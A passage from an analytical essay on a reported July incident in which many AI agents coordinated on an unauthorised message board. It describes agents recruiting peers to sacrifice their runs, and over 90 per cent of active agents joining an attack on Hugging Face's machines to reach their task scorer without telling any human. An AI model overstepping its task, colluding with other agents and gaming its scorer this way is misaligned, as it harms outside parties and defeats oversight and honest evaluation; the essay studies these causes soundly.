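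The agents also developed conventions, including calls to hold or veto an action. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding when the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file. When the first agent came back, it thanked its teammate. Other attempts went badly. In one, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

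One convention spread among the agents much as an invention spreads among people. An agent created a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told others about it. Several hours after that, a third agent looked at a mailbox and copied the design. The third agent's copying is a clear case of learning from others, and there was no separate reward for copying during the incident.

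**Persuasion.** Running some of the experiments was likely to make an agent fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, another pressed it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that it did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. METR could not confirm that the agent ran the experiment.

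Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another continued but would not shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. An agent also proposed emailing a researcher for access to data and asked the others for consent, but ethical objections stopped the plan.

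METR describes no agent that told a human what was happening. This does not show that the agents decided to protect their peers, because they may never have considered alerting anyone.

### Whether the models had trained together

Whether this case supports the claim that social behaviour must be designed depends on how the models were trained, and most of that information is not public. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this could explain why they accepted requests from the board. METR did not investigate this, and OpenAI removed details of the research model's training from the published report. It is therefore unknown how much of the training took place in groups, or what kind of collaboration it rewarded.

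If that training produced the cooperation, the incident does not contradict the claim, because developers had tried to produce social behaviour, even though it appeared where they did not want it.

Developers may also have run multi-agent RL unintentionally. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If finding help on these boards made agents more likely to complete their tasks, RL would have strengthened their habit of looking for such boards. This would count against the broad claim as applied to learning from others and strategic dealing, but no published evidence shows that RL had this effect.

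### What the ape-language experiments got wrong

The agents' messages are full of excitement, loyalty and sacrifice. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against taking such messages at face value in research on whether AI systems scheme against their users. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers, who raised her like a child, noted impressive moments without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast, but he recorded all of his own chimpanzee Nim's interactions with trainers. Nim's longest sequence, 16 signs, was begging for an orange. The recordings showed that the trainers had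 been prompting Nim without realising it, as people had once done with the horse Clever Hans.

Accounts of the July incident risk relying too heavily on anecdote. The most striking messages come from a collection too large for anyone to read in full, and METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search and summarise it. The investigators found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing, and they warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The number of agents that joined the attack is stronger evidence than any quotation, although METR also used AI to produce many of its counts.

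The incident also has no control group. To find out whether impossible tasks caused the cooperation, researchers would need to give similar agents solvable tasks and access to the same board. The other two studies are better controlled. Li and colleagues compared their results with shuffled votes and random posts, and Ashery and colleagues randomised the order of the names so that agents could not simply favour the first on the list.

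Unconscious prompting is the main problem on Moltbook, where an owner's instructions may explain what looks like an agent's own initiative. It is less of a problem in the July incident, because nobody at OpenAI was coaxing the agents to cooperate while they worked. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise experiments that use contrived stories to elicit bad behaviour, but OpenAI had not set out to make the agents collude, so that objection doesn't apply here.

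However, the agents could prompt one another, and language models tend to follow instructions. A message asking for a volunteer looks much like a request from a user. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to rule out mundane explanations, such as instruction-following, before interesting ones. One agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." That could express loyalty, but it could equally be obedience to the latest instruction.

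Summerfield and colleagues add that a model's chain of thought may not reveal what determines its actions. Writing "altruistic" does not show that an agent values anyone's success. The comparison with apes is limited, though, because critics doubted that Nim could use language at all. The agents undoubtedly divided up work and attacked a company together, and the doubt is about their motives for doing so.

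### Why the agents helped one another

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to pass their tests and other agents were useful to them. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, suggested that an agent trying very hard to finish a task may find communication and concealment useful. The agents' stated reasons mostly fit this explanation. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers, giving something back or strengthening the group.

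Agents that cared only about their own success should have let others do the shared work, but the investigators did not notice agents doing this. They also found few explicit trades. Many agents shared discoveries that could no longer help them, and some took risks for the group. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, however, agents exploited partners that could not punish them.

The sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for other agents than they seem, because many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 3 in total. It therefore has reason to volunteer even if it values another agent's success only a hundredth as much as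 its own. Sacrifices by agents with a good chance of passing would be much stronger evidence.

Habits learned from human text could explain the form the cooperation took. People in offices assign owners to tasks, set deadlines and thank colleagues who cover for them, and a model can reproduce this without anyone training it to run a team. This fits Evans and colleagues' view that models inherit social intelligence from human communication. But these habits don't explain why the agents cooperated so readily in wrongdoing. Human text also describes plenty of people who refuse, cheat their partners or call the police, so something else must have made those responses rare.

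The agents may also have cooperated because they were nearly identical. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and METR suggests that copies of the same model working on similar tasks share a lot of context. Two copies may invent the same mailbox because they are the same network facing the same problem.

Identical agents can also have a selfish reason to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, a copy in the same situation tends to make the same choice as the agent, so cooperating can benefit the agent, as it does against tit-for-tat. A selfish agent that treats its copies' choices as tied to its own could therefore cooperate with them even in a single round. But copies that cooperate may not have reasoned this way, since copies will often make the same choice without considering one another.

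Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, though both models came from the same company. The agents in the naming game were identical too, and Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups of models to future work. The agents on Moltbook have different prompts and owners, and no such coordination was found among them, but they also had no common task. Running the naming game with several different models, and giving a group of identical agents unrelated goals, would help separate the effect of similarity from that of a shared aim.

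None of these explanations requires the agents to care about one another, and several may be true at once. Even if some agents valued their peers' success, that concern did not extend to the people at Hugging Face. Byrnes had similarly warned that AI agents evolved in groups might develop social instincts only towards each other.
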